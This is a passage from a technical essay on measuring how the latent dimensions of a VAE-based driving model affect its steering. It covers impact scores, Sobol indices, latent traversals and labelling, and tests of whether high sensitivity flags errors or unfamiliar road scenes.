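One forward and one backward pass through the controller give the gradients for all 32 dimensions, while the impact score takes 65 runs. Multiplying each gradient by (8/3)σ gives the impact score that a linear controller would have. For dataset-scaled steps, the multiplier is (8/3) times the dataset spread.

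Comparing this prediction with the measured score is a test of linearity that takes little compute. If the linear prediction is 0.5° and the measured score is 0.48°, the gradient can adequately replace the measured score for that image. If the measured score is 2°, the response becomes steeper somewhere within the step. The measured score can also be lower than predicted, for example because a controller near its steering limit can have a high gradient on one side and none on the other.

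An unscaled gradient has its own bias because it depends on the latent dimension's units, which are arbitrary. If a model stored dimension A at ten times its present scale and the controller divided it by ten, the car would drive identically, but the gradient would fall from 4° to 0.4° per unit. Multiplying the gradient by a spread in the same units removes this bias.

When a planner outputs a path, the engineer should subtract the paths planned before and after changing a latent dimension, and then measure the size of the difference. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) altered one pixel at a time in an image classifier's input, measured the length of a layer's output vector before and after, and subtracted one length from the other. For a planned path, that method would give zero if a swerve one metre to the left became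 an equal swerve to the right.

### Joint effects and Sobol indices

Changing one dimension at a time can miss effects that appear only when two change together. Suppose the steering command is 3° × a × b, where a and b are latent dimensions. On an image where a and b are both 0, changing either one alone doesn't change the steering, so both have a gradient and an impact score of zero. But raising both by 1 changes the steering by 3°.

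Averaging over many images recovers part of this. On images where b = 1, dimension a has a slope of 3° per unit, so its average score is well above zero. But the engineer sees only that the score for a varies widely between images, not that the effect of a depends on b.

Interactions can be large in driving models. In the planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied, interactions between the image, the route instruction and the car's recent motion accounted for 35.4% of the variation in the sparse-autoencoder entries. That figure describes how the inputs affect the entries, and interactions between the entries could account for a different share of the variation in steering.

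Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the dimensions and their combinations. The first-order index of a dimension is the share of the variance due to that dimension alone, averaged over the values of the others. The total index adds every interaction that involves it:

S = Var(E[y | z_j]) / Var(y)

T = 1 − Var(E[y | all dimensions except z_j]) / Var(y)

E[y | z_j] is the average command when dimension j has a given value and the others vary. If a and b in the earlier example are independent standard normal variables, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1, because all of the steering variance comes from the interaction, which counts in full towards both totals. The total index is never smaller than the first-order index, as *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) notes. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box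 Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses the difference between the two to find interactions, and treats an input with a low total index as unimportant to the output.

For a linear controller with independent dimensions, both indices for a dimension equal its squared slope times its variance in the dataset, divided by the total steering variance. If A and B were the only dimensions, A would account for 99.9% of the steering variance.

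The computing time goes into sampling. A standard method needs N × (d + 2) runs, where d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of sample points. Miao and Matveev estimated the indices for a diabetes classifier with eight inputs, using between 128 and 65,536 points, and found that even this small network needed many points to separate the confidence intervals. For 32 latent dimensions, 65,536 points would mean 2.2 million runs. The encoder does not have to run again, so a controller that does 10,000 runs a second would finish in under four minutes.

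Miao and Matveev considered the method impractical for large image networks and did not apply it to one with 3,072 numbers per input. The planners with dense feature grids raise the same difficulty. As a shortcut, *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* groups variables and estimates indices for the groups, which would also suit a pair of latent dimensions that encode one circular quantity. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) instead fits a simpler surrogate model and calculates the indices from its coefficients, so they are only as accurate as the surrogate.

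The usual calculation also assumes that the dimensions vary independently. If bright scenes in the dataset are nearly always dry, independent sampling will produce many latent vectors for bright, wet scenes. The controller's output on those vectors counts towards the indices as much as its output on vectors for scenes that are common in the dataset.

| Measure | Controller runs for 32 dimensions | Main limitation |
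|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One forward and one backward pass per image | Depends on the units of the dimension and ignores curvature |
| Impact score | 65 per image | Gives long steps to nearly unused dimensions |
| Same score with dataset-scaled steps | 65 per image | Can produce unrealistic latent vectors |
| Sobol indices | 139,264 in total with 4,096 points | Assume independent dimensions and average over scenes |

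### A controller with memory

Bairouk and colleagues write the controller as a function of z alone, which leaves out its recurrent state. The engineer saves this state before the first run and restores it before each of the other two, so that all three runs start from the same state.

Even with the controller's state fixed, a latent dimension can be shifted in one frame or in several. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2020), which introduced the type of neuron used in this controller, gives the neuron's effective time constant as τ/(1 + τf), where τ is a fixed constant and f depends on the input and the current state. If τ is 1 second, the effective time constant is 1 second when f = 0 and 0.25 seconds when f = 3 per second.

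Suppose frames arrive every 0.1 seconds and f stays constant. A shift lasting one frame moves the slower neuron about 10% of the way to its new level and the faster one 33%. After 16 frames, the length of Bairouk and colleagues' training sequences, the slower neuron has moved 80% of the way and the faster one almost 100%. A single-frame score can therefore make a dimension look unimportant because the controller had too little time to respond.

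A single-frame shift resembles a brief flash of glare, while a sustained one resembles rain. To measure the effect of a sustained shift, the engineer restores the saved state, replays 16 recorded frames with the same shift applied to each, and compares the final command with that of an unshifted replay. Because the images come from the recorded drive, the test does not capture how the car's view would change if it steered differently.

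A planner can have other inputs that need to be held fixed too. When Gagvani and colleagues tested edited images, they kept the car's past motion and the route instruction fixed. Changing either would have altered the plan even if the image had stayed the same.

### Agreement between images and between training runs

An average score can hide a response that reverses direction from one scene to the next. Gagvani and colleagues raised their sparse-autoencoder entries by several amounts and measured the size of the effect. They also measured whether the output kept changing in the same direction as the step grew, in what share of scenes it moved in the usual direction, and how much of the entry's total effect fell on one aspect of the plan.

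The best entry for braking changed it by 0.72 standard deviations at the largest step. The effect had the expected direction and order in every scene tested, and 72% of the entry's total effect was on braking. The best entry for path curvature had an effect of 0.47 standard deviations but was consistent in only 64% of scenes. The tests used the scenes where each entry was most active, so these figures do not describe its typical effect.

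Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, which can make a score look more stable than it is. At 30 frames per second, 1,000 consecutive frames cover only 33 seconds of driving. To estimate the score's uncertainty, an engineer should resample whole drives rather than single frames.

Comparing training runs is harder because dimension 2 in one model may not correspond to dimension 2 in another. Kumar and Poole show that, under certain conditions, two VAEs that minimize their loss can differ only in the order and signs of their dimensions. One condition is that the encoder variances are all different. If two are equal, the model can mix those dimensions without increasing the loss.

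In experiments on artificial data with two latent dimensions, runs closer to the best loss converged on the same axes. Larger models may stop well short of the best loss. To compare two models, an engineer can run the same images through both encoders and pair the dimensions whose means correlate most strongly, positively or negatively. If a dimension in one model correlates moderately with several in the other, the models have divided the scene differently, and their scores for individual dimensions are not comparable.

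### A procedure for scoring a model

The thresholds and sample sizes below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. Choose about 1,000 frames from at least 20 separate drives, including bends, junctions and poor light. Replay each drive up to the chosen frame and save the controller's state just before it.
2. Calculate the average KL and dataset spread of every dimension on a validation set. List dimensions with an average KL below 0.01 separately, because a high score for one of them probably reflects untrained connections.
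3. Encode each frame and start from the means. Shift each dimension up and down by two encoder standard deviations, then by a quarter, a half and the whole of its dataset spread. Restore the saved state before every run. This takes 257 runs per frame.
4. Record the signed steering changes as well as the impact scores. Also calculate the gradients, and mark any dimension whose measured score differs from the linear prediction by more than a quarter.
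5. Decode and re-encode a sample of the shifted vectors. Where a shift disappears or moves other dimensions, use a shorter step or shift the linked dimensions together.
6. Report the median score for each dimension and its range between drives, separately for each step size. Keep the rankings apart if they disagree, since an average of them would have no clear meaning.
7. Repeat the test with shifts sustained over 16 frames for the ten highest-ranked dimensions and for any that the linearity check marked.
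8. Estimate total Sobol indices with 1,024 points, then double the number until the order of the leading dimensions stops changing. Look for pairs of dimensions that interact wherever a total index is much larger than the first-order one.
9. Train the model at least three times from different random starting weights, match the dimensions and compare the rankings.
10. Set the lowest-ranked half of the dimensions to their dataset averages and replay the drives. If the steering changes noticeably, the ranking has missed something. Miao and Matveev did a similar test by retraining their diabetes classifier on half of its inputs. Its accuracy was about 80% with the four most influential inputs and 69% with the other four, compared with 82.5% with all eight.

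## Working out what a latent dimension represents

An engineer can learn from a high impact score that the steering depends on dimension 7, but not whether dimension 7 represents a lane marking or a patch of glare. The usual way to find out is latent traversal, in which the engineer encodes an image, varies that dimension in steps, decodes each altered vector and looks at how the picture changes.

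### Looking at the decoded images

Amini and colleagues published traversals for six of their 25 dimensions. Apart from the steering dimension, they judged what these represented by looking at the decoded images, in which features such as lane markings, nearby vehicles and weather changed. They did not describe the remaining 19.

They also drew several latent vectors for the same image, decoded each one and mapped the pixels that varied most. Reconstruction was most uncertain around adjacent vehicles, on the horizon and where snow lay beside the road, probably because 25 numbers can't hold such details. A traversal that seems to add a car or some snow therefore calls for caution, because it changes parts of the picture that the decoder reproduces poorly.

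Inspection by eye also takes a lot of work. A dimension for lane markings may change nothing on an unmarked road, so each dimension needs traversals from several starting images. For a model with 32 dimensions, seven steps from each of 20 starting images produce 4,480 decoded images, and retraining the model means repeating the inspection.

### Automatic labels from a segmentation network

To replace the human viewer, Bairouk and colleagues built a tool that labels each dimension with the kind of object it affects. For one image and one dimension, the algorithm runs as follows:

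1. Decode the latent vector twice, with the dimension raised and lowered by two encoder standard deviations.
2. Subtract the lowered image from the raised one and divide the result by its largest value.
3. Keep the pixels above the 90th percentile of this difference.
4. Group neighbouring kept pixels into connected regions.
5. Find the most common class in each region, such as road or vehicle, using DeepLabV3+, a network that assigns a class to every pixel.
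6. Add one to that class's count.

In the written description, the class with the most kept pixels becomes the label, but the printed algorithm gives each region one vote. The top tenth of a 78 by 200 pixel image is 1,560 pixels. Suppose 1,500 of them form one region on the road and the rest form six specks of ten pixels each in the trees. Counting pixels gives "road" with 96% of the total, but counting regions gives "trees" by six to one. Counting pixels is safer because small specks are often decoder noise.

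Bairouk and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a few pairs of images and dimensions, and report that some dimensions responded to road edges or vehicle silhouettes. They don't measure how often the labels are right, and the algorithm has three faults that could produce wrong labels.

### Unused dimensions also get labels

Step 3 keeps a tenth of the pixels however small the change is. If a dimension has collapsed, the largest difference between the two decoded images might be 0.01% of the brightness range. Dividing by the largest value scales that difference to 1, and 1,560 pixels still pass. They will probably be scattered across the image, so the votes roughly follow the area of each class and the dimension gets a label such as "road". The tool was meant to help with uninformative dimensions, but this division discards the size of the change, which would reveal them.

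An engineer can fix this by recording the size of the difference before the division and leaving the dimension unlabeled if that size is below a minimum or the dimension's average KL is near zero. The step should also be longer, because a step of two encoder standard deviations barely changes the image. Under Kumar and Poole's approximation, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences between the two decoded images is at most about 4s, where s is the assumed pixel noise. With the 2024 loss weights, s is about 0.07, so the limit is about 0.28. Spread over 15,600 pixels, that is about 0.2% of the brightness range per pixel, which is too small to see.

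Here too, it works better to scale each step to the spread of that dimension's means across the dataset. The steps are then long enough to show what a dimension in use does, while a collapsed dimension barely moves because its means barely vary.

Even for a dimension in use, the engineer should compare the classes of the kept pixels with those in the whole image. The numbers below are invented.

| Class | Share of image | Share of kept pixels | Ratio |
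|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 45% | 48% | 1.1 |
| Trees | 25% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Vehicles | 3% | 15% | 5.0 |
| Other | 27% | 17% | 0.6 |

Road has the most kept pixels, but only because it covers so much of the picture. The pixels this dimension affects fall on vehicles five times as often as randomly chosen pixels would.

### Darkening pixels drop out

The difference in step 2 is signed, so the top tenth is the pixels that brighten most as the dimension rises. Suppose raising a dimension adds a dark van to a pale road. The van's pixels darken and rank lowest, so the label comes from whatever brightened most, perhaps the sky. If training had happened to store the same factor with the opposite sign, the van's pixels would have ranked highest.

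The exception is when every pixel darkens. The largest value is then negative, and dividing by it reverses all the signs, so the pixels that darkened most are kept. If even one pixel brightened slightly, this would not happen.

To find labels that depend on the order of the raised and lowered images, the engineer can swap the two images and see whether the label changes. Using the absolute difference between them, summed over the three colour channels, removes this dependence.

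### Errors from the decoder and the segmentation network

If the decoder can't reconstruct distant cars, no dimension will be labelled "vehicle" for them, even if the encoder represents them and the steering responds to them. The segmentation network also makes mistakes and can only choose from a fixed list of classes. Each class names the region where the image changed, which may not be what changed. For example, a shadow across the road is labelled "road", and dusk could be labelled "sky".

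About 50 frames with hand-outlined objects are enough to separate the two sources of error. Comparing the outlines with the segmentation of the camera images shows the segmentation network's mistakes. The engineer then decodes the same frames without altering them and segments the results. If the network detects a car in the camera image but not in the decoded one, either the decoder has lost the car or blurring has kept the network from recognizing it. Either way, the lack of a "vehicle" label means little.

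### Descriptions from a language model

*LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is a newer method that can produce labels such as "the scene gets darker", which a list of object classes can't express. It moves a dimension from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5 and gives the five decoded images to a multimodal language model, which describes the pattern in a sentence. The model also receives a second row of images in which another dimension has a different value, and the prompt states that both rows show the same pattern. This discourages descriptions that fit only one starting point.

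The method collects several answers and measures how similar they are to one another. If the average similarity is below 0.26, it returns "No clear explanation", which lets it leave an unused dimension unlabelled. Zhu and colleagues chose this threshold to match human judgements on their datasets of faces, animals, churches and simple shapes, so a driving model would need its own.

The score measured how closely each description's wording matched descriptions written by three human annotators. On images of coloured 3D shapes, GPT-4o scored 5.5 out of 100 without the method and 25.4 with it. Removing the prompt about a shared pattern lowered the score to 5.4, and removing the similarity threshold lowered it to 17.0, so the prompt mattered more. However, the annotators saw the same decoded images as the language model, so a decoder error would have misled both.

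### A dimension that followed velocity

Mammen and colleagues could check their labels against physical measurements, because their manoeuvre generator works on recorded movements instead of images. Each manoeuvre has 100 time steps, and each step records the time, the other car's position across the road and its speed along the road. Dimension 5, one of the nine unlabelled dimensions, came to follow the car's speed along the road.

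The first sign of a link to velocity was that the distribution of the dimension's values had several peaks, like that of the velocities in the data. This is weak evidence, since two quantities can have the same distribution without matching on any individual manoeuvre. Dimension 2's distribution also had several peaks, yet that dimension explained no more than 3% of the variation in any of the 12 measures of motion.

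Mammen and colleagues then predicted each measure from one dimension at a time, testing on manoeuvres left out of the fit. Dimension 5 explained about 76% of the variation in starting speed and 75% in final speed. No other dimension explained more than 8% of either. This showed that the encoder stores speed in dimension 5, but not that the decoder uses it, so they also ran a traversal. The correlation between the dimension's value and the speed of the decoded manoeuvre was 0.87. Raising the dimension by 0.2 changed each speed by 0.16 of its standard deviation in the data, and each of the other ten measures by 0.03 or less.

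This is good evidence for the label. Nobody chose which dimension should represent speed, but the finding is less surprising because speed was one of the model's inputs and varied a great deal. The best single principal component explained 71% of the variation in starting speed and 72% in final speed, almost as much as dimension 5. A single camera image doesn't show how fast the car is going, so this result doesn't suggest that a VAE trained on single images would have a speed dimension.

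The match also depended on how many latent dimensions the model had. With six, the best dimension explained 54% of the variation in starting speed and 42% in final speed. With 12, the best dimension explained 79% and 77%. Mammen and colleagues list only one random seed, so it is unclear how often retraining would produce the same dimension.

The other dimensions were less tidy.

| Dimension | Measure it explained best | Share of variation |
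|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied to manoeuvre type) | Starting position across the road | 76% |
| 9 | Final position across the road | 64% |
| 4 | Change in speed | 50% |
| 7 | Acceleration before the lane change | 12% |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 | Various | 15% or less |

Dimension 0 also explained 58% of the variation in average sideways speed, and dimension 4 explained about a third of the variation in acceleration during the lane change. No single dimension explained more than 6% of the variation in how long any phase of the manoeuvre lasted, but a small neural network given all ten dimensions explained between 46% and 66%. An engineer who labelled the dimensions one by one would wrongly conclude that the model stored nothing about timing.

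### Testing a label in a simulator

For a model that takes images, a simulator can supply the measurements that a traversal lacks. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, set out the basic comparison. It changes one factor in the input, holds the others constant and subtracts the original encoding from the new one:

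Δz = E(altered image) − E(original image)

Here E is the encoder. If a dimension is labeled correctly, its value should change when the labeled factor changes and stay the same when other factors change.

In an invented example, a traversal suggests that dimension 7 represents rain. To test this, the engineer renders 200 pairs of scenes with the same road, traffic and lighting, but with rain in only one scene of each pair. The engineer encodes both scenes, takes the difference between their latent means in dimension 7, and divides it by the spread of that dimension across the dataset. The engineer then repeats the test for other factors.

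| Factor changed | Average shift | Pairs in which dimension 7 rose |
|---|---|---|
| Falling rain and wet road | 1.4 | 96% |
| Wet road only | 1.3 | 95% |
| Falling rain only | 0.1 | 54% |
| Noon to dusk | 0.2 | 55% |
| Van added ahead | 0.0 | 49% |
| Car moved 0.5 m sideways | −0.1 | 47% |

The dimension represents a wet road, not rain. Its value would stay low in the first moments of a shower and high while the road was still drying afterward. A test that only switched the rain on and off, with the road getting wet each time, would have wrongly suggested that the dimension represents rain.

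The engineer should also report the average absolute shift, because a dimension that rises in half of the scenes and falls in the other half can have an average shift near zero. Rendering the same scene twice with different raindrop positions shows how large a shift to expect when nothing relevant has changed.

Testing 32 dimensions against ten factors takes 320 comparisons, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate would find about 16 links even if none existed. Labels proposed on one set of scenes therefore need testing on another. The second set should include night scenes and different kinds of road, because a dimension might respond to wet tarmac only when the sky is bright enough to reflect in it.

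Many dimensions may not represent a single factor. Roy and colleagues trained six types of autoencoder on five sets of images and scored how close each dimension came to depending on only one factor, with 1 as a perfect score. A standard VAE scored 0.67 on coloured 3D shapes, whose factors vary independently. It scored 0.10 on photographs of faces, where attributes tend to occur together, and none of the other types did better. Road scenes also have correlated factors, such as rain and dark skies. If rain changes five dimensions at once, the engineer should fit a prediction of rain from all the dimensions together and test that combination instead of labelling one dimension "rain".

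Measuring how concentrated a dimension's effect is within the picture can't replace the test. A dimension that controls only overall brightness affects every pixel, so it scores low even though its meaning is clear. The measure also ignores the size of the effect. One type of autoencoder scored unusually high on simple shapes even though changing its dimensions hardly altered the images.

A simulator test is only informative if the encoder responds to rendered images much as it does to real ones. Before testing a model trained on real video, the engineer should check that ordinary simulated scenes produce latent values within the range produced by the training data. If they don't, a better choice is to use pairs of real frames taken on the same stretch of road at the same time of day, one when the road is dry and one when it is wet. Traffic will differ within each pair, so the engineer will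 need more pairs than with the simulator.

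## Testing whether high sensitivity marks errors or unfamiliar inputs

The evidence that output sensitivity can reveal failures comes from one comparison. Bairouk and colleagues sorted frames by steering error and compared the impact scores of the worst and best tenths. The scores ranged from about 0.1 to 2.5 on the worst tenth and from 0 to 0.5 on the best. Dimension 2 varied most on the worst frames and much less on the best ones.

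The model's steering was therefore more sensitive, on the whole, in frames where it was badly wrong. But nobody appears to have tested whether an engineer can use a high sensitivity score to find errors or unfamiliar inputs.

### The case for the claim

Bairouk and colleagues suggest that the accurate frames come from stable, predictable driving, and that the wide swings in dimension 2 may reflect something critical, such as a moving obstacle or unexpected surroundings. They conclude that engineers can use the dimensions with high and variable scores to find failure modes and situations missing from the training data, then collect more data on them. They also propose using the score to choose difficult frames for labelling and retraining.

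A plausible mechanism could explain this, although they don't describe it explicitly. Training teaches the controller to ignore shifts the size of the encoder noise, but only around the encodings of training images. If an unfamiliar image is encoded elsewhere, the controller has not learned to ignore such shifts there, and a shift of two encoder standard deviations may change the steering a great deal. The score would then rise in unfamiliar scenes, and an engineer could calculate it on the road, where there is no human driver's command to compare with the controller's.

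### What the comparison leaves out

Bairouk and colleagues had no out-of-distribution test set. Their ten test segments came from the same five hours of recordings as the training data. They report no detection rate. They also don't compare the impact score with any other score, even one as simple as the size of the steering command.

They also sorted the frames by error, which they knew only because a human had driven the route. A monitor has to infer the error from the score, and how well it can do so depends mostly on the middle 80% of frames. Suppose there are 10,000 test frames and the alarm threshold is 0.5. None of the 1,000 best frames sets off the alarm, and perhaps 400 of the 1,000 worst do. If 1% of the 8,000 frames in between also exceed the threshold, they add 80 alarms, and 83% of all alarms fall on the worst tenth. If 10% exceed it, they add 800, and the share drops to 33%.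 The published ranges are compatible with either rate.

An alarm also needs one number per frame, but the impact score gives 32, and Bairouk and colleagues don't propose a way to combine them. Taking the highest would make the alarm depend on whichever dimension has the longest steps, and averaging could hide a single dimension with a large effect.

Part of the association may come from the model's own noise. If the model steered from random draws instead of means, a frame with a high impact score would also have a noisier command and so, on average, a larger error. For a linear controller with a score of 2.5 in one dimension, the random draw in that dimension alone gives the command a standard deviation of about 0.94. Steering from the means would remove this error, so a score that detected only this error would be of little use.

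### Sharp bends as an alternative explanation

Bends could produce the whole pattern. If the model misjudges the road's curvature by 10%, the error is 2° when the correct steering command is 20° and 0.1° when it is 1°. Sensitivity also grows with curvature, because if shifting a latent dimension changes the model's curvature estimate by 10%, the command moves by 2° in the bend and by 0.1° on the nearly straight road. Bends are also rarer in the data, and weighting them more heavily in training doesn't guarantee that errors on them are as small as on straight roads.

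In the following invented example, the score says nothing about errors once the type of road is known.

| | Straight road | Bends | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Large error | 180 | 400 | 580 |
| High score | 450 | 600 | 1,050 |
| Large error and high score | 9 | 240 | 249 |

In bends, 60% of the frames with large errors have high scores, as do 60% of the other frames. On straight roads, both figures are 5%. But across both road types combined, 43% of the frames with large errors have high scores, compared with 8.5% of the rest. An engineer who saw only the combined figures would think the score was a good warning of errors.

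To test for this, the engineer can compare frames from bends of similar sharpness, such as those with a radius of 50 to 100 m, driven at similar speeds. The radius should come from the car's recorded path, because using the model's command would misclassify a frame on which the model failed to turn as a straight road.

Suppose the sensitivity score detects large errors with an AUROC of 0.8 over all frames. If the AUROC drops to 0.5 within each group of similar bends, the score has only detected bends, which the steering command already shows. If it stays near 0.7, bends don't explain the association. A drop is quite possible, since Advani and colleagues found that monitors of a planner's heading errors did well overall but were near chance when tested only on strongly curved paths.

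Junctions need the same treatment because a model without a route instruction can't predict which way the driver will go at a fork. Its error may be large, and a small change in a latent dimension may switch its steering from one branch to the other, even if the training data contained that fork many times.

### The only follow-up

Bairouk and colleagues presented their paper at the robotics conference IROS in 2024. Only one later paper appears to have used their tool, and it shares several authors with theirs. *Optical Flow Matters* (Makiyeh, Bastourous and colleagues, 2024) added optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves between frames, to the camera images. The VAE model's average squared error on the same Boston recordings fell from 5.68 to 1.82.

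Makiyeh and colleagues then calculated impact scores on one of the ten test segments, using a fixed shift of 0.3 in every dimension. On the worst tenth of frames, the model with optical flow had consistently higher scores than the camera-only model. They suggest that the optical-flow model may therefore be better at recognizing out-of-distribution situations. Its error also changed less when they shifted its latent dimensions, which they interpret as robustness.

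Counting high sensitivity as a merit in one test and low sensitivity as a merit in another is inconsistent unless the model is sensitive only when something is wrong. Showing this would require comparing bad frames with ordinary frames in the same model, but Makiyeh and colleagues compare the bad frames of two models. A model with high scores on every frame would pass their comparison, even though its scores wouldn't separate bad frames from ordinary ones. The fixed shift of 0.3 also makes the two models hard to compare, because latent units are arbitrary and the same shift may be a larger change for one model than for the other.

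The choice of segment also matters, because Makiyeh and colleagues used the second, one of the easiest, where the errors were 1.48 for the camera-only model and 0.60 for the one with optical flow. On the fourth segment the errors were 23.98 and 9.23, and all nine models they trained did worst there. The fourth segment would be a natural place to test whether impact scores rise when the model's errors are large, but they don't report any scores for it.

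The results by segment help answer the older question of whether using a VAE reduces accuracy. With camera images alone, the VAE model had a larger error than the convolutional model on all ten segments, by 2.0 on average. With optical flow, the average gap shrank to 0.18.

### Unfamiliar inputs with low sensitivity

Sensitivity can fall as an input becomes more unusual. For example, suppose a simple controller's steering command is y = tanh(z), where z is the only latent dimension. The tanh function is steep around zero and levels off towards −1 and 1, much as a steering command does near its limit. Let the encoder standard deviation be 0.1, so the impact score uses shifts of 0.2.

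At z = 0, a typical value, the shifted commands are −0.197 and 0.197, and the impact score is 0.263. At z = 4, the three commands are 0.9990, 0.9993 and 0.9996, and the score is about 0.0004. If z follows the standard normal distribution in training, a value at least this far from zero occurs about once in 16,000 frames. An alarm for high scores would miss this rare input because its score is about 700 times lower than the score at z = 0.

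The encoder might be less certain about the unusual image, which would lengthen the shifts. But even if its standard deviation rose tenfold, to 1, the score at z = 4 would be only 0.024. By contrast, with the original standard deviation of 0.1, the KL term rises from 1.8 at z = 0 to 9.8 at z = 4 because the mean is farther from zero.

Flagging low scores instead of high ones doesn't solve the problem, because whether unfamiliar inputs score high or low depends on the shape of the controller's response in regions the training data hardly reached, where an engineer knows least about it. With y = 0.1z³, for example, the score is 0.001 at z = 0 and 1.28 at z = 4. With a linear controller, the gradient is the same for every image, so the impact score differs between images only when the encoder standard deviation does. Running the controller then adds no information beyond the standard deviations.

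On the road, all four combinations of sensitivity and familiarity can occur.

| Sensitivity | Input | Example | Result of an alarm for high sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Familiar | A fork that appears often in the training data, where a slight change in lane position switches the steering from one branch to the other | Alarm, though nothing is new |
| High | Unfamiliar | Fresh snow that covers all but faint traces of the lane markings | Correct alarm |
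| Low | Familiar | A straight, dry road with clear markings | Correctly silent |
| Low | Unfamiliar | Roadworks where temporary yellow lines replace the white ones, but the encoder represents only the white | Silent while the car follows the wrong lines |

The roadworks are the most dangerous case. If the encoder leaves out whatever is new, the latent vector looks ordinary, and no score based on it alone can reveal the problem. The alarm at the fork is false if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs, but may be correct if the aim is to detect errors, so an engineer has to choose between those aims before counting false alarms.

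### Gradient-based scores for image classifiers

Of the scores that researchers have tested at scale, gradient-based OOD scores are the most similar to the impact score. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which output a probability for each class. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced the best-known score, GradNorm. It uses KL divergence to measure how far the predicted probabilities are from being equal for all classes, then calculates the gradient of that divergence with respect to the weights of the network's last layer. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

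Output sensitivity uses a different gradient because it varies the latent dimensions, not the weights. This difference matters when predicting whether the score should rise or fall for unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues found that GradNorm was higher for familiar images. When they replaced GradNorm's equal-probability target with one that put all the probability on the predicted class, unfamiliar images had the larger gradients, but the two groups overlapped more.

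On networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.863 over four sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.827 for the next-best method. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, GradNorm wrongly accepted 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 71.0% for the other method.

The gradient may have had little to do with this success. Huang and colleagues showed that the score is a product of two simpler quantities:

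GradNorm = (sum of |h|) × (sum over classes of |1/C − p|)

Here h is the list of features entering the last layer, C is the number of classes, and p is the predicted probability of a class. The formula uses the standard temperature of 1. With three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 make the second factor 1.13, while 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 make it 0.13. So GradNorm is high when the features are large and the classifier is confident.

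*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) compared seven gradient-based scores with two that need no gradients, on six pairings of small image datasets. GradNorm had an average AUROC of 0.906, while its second factor alone had 0.935. The experiment gives no reason to calculate a gradient, but it doesn't prove that the gradient is harmful, because the results varied between pairings by more than this gap.

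A steering network outputs a number instead of class probabilities, so it has only the first factor. If the last layer calculates the command as a weighted sum of the features h, the gradient of the command with respect to the weights is h, so the gradient's size is the size of h.

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested the size of the features and 14 other OOD scores on networks that predict physical properties of crystals, such as stiffness. The size of the features had an average AUROC of 0.500, which is chance, and the best of the 15 scores reached 0.531. The paper did not test GradNorm or sensitivity to latent dimensions, and crystal data is very different from driving data. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a score proven on classifiers will work on a steering model, which also predicts a number. Training a network to predict a number does not separate its features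 into groups by class, as training a classifier does.

Part of the problem was that the changes often didn't make the networks' predictions worse. The prediction error was larger on the unfamiliar crystals than on the familiar ones in only 153 of the 264 settings. In those settings, scores based on distance or density did better as the gap in error grew. The scores were also somewhat better at finding bad predictions than at finding unfamiliar crystals. On one set of trained networks, rejecting the predictions that a score flagged improved on random rejection by 14% to 37% as much as perfect knowledge of the errors would have.

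Recent papers describe opposite gradient effects under the name GradNorm. *DAVIS* (2026) follows Huang and colleagues in treating large gradients as a sign of familiar inputs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the name for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image, and states that unfamiliar images often produce larger gradients. Both can be right, because they describe different gradients of different losses. The impact score is closer to the input gradient, but it measures changes in the command rather than in a loss.

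Newer methods don't rely on the size of a single gradient. Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, observed that the gradients that would strengthen a classifier's prediction point in similar directions near a familiar image and in conflicting directions near an unfamiliar one. An engineer could try this on a driving model by calculating the steering gradient at 20 random draws around an image's mean and measuring how well their directions agree. *Medix* (2025) works on a whole batch of unlabelled data. It repeatedly removes the items whose removal brings the batch's typical gradient closest to the average for familiar data, and treats the removed items as OOD. This resembles the proposal to use impact scores to choose frames for labelling, where a wrong choice wastes some effort but doesn't put anyone in danger.

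Rankings of OOD scores also change between benchmarks. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from those of the training data, relative to their usual spread. It did worst in the 2021 experiments by Huang and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.620. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which compares 21 detectors on a harder set of images, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 percentage points of the best on every network. A good result for the impact score on one kind of unfamiliar scene would therefore need to be repeated on others.

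### An experiment that would decide the matter

An engineer could first use the existing Boston recordings to test whether high impact scores mark errors. This would mean calculating the impact score and error for every frame in all ten test segments, then measuring the score's AUROC for detecting large errors, first over all frames and then within bends of similar sharpness. If the score does no better than chance within bends, the published comparison is much weaker evidence that high sensitivity marks errors. This test can't show whether the score detects unfamiliar inputs, because the recordings don't include a condition that was deliberately kept out of training.

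A simulator is the best setting for this test because the same route can be driven in several conditions. The engineer trains the VAE and the controller on 200 routes in dry daylight and reserves five other conditions for the final test, for example night, heavy rain, fog, temporary lane markings and a trailer parked partly in the lane. During development, the engineer uses light rain and dusk to decide how to combine the 32 impact scores into one, how long the shifts should be and whether a high or a low score sets off the alarm, and then changes nothing before the final test.

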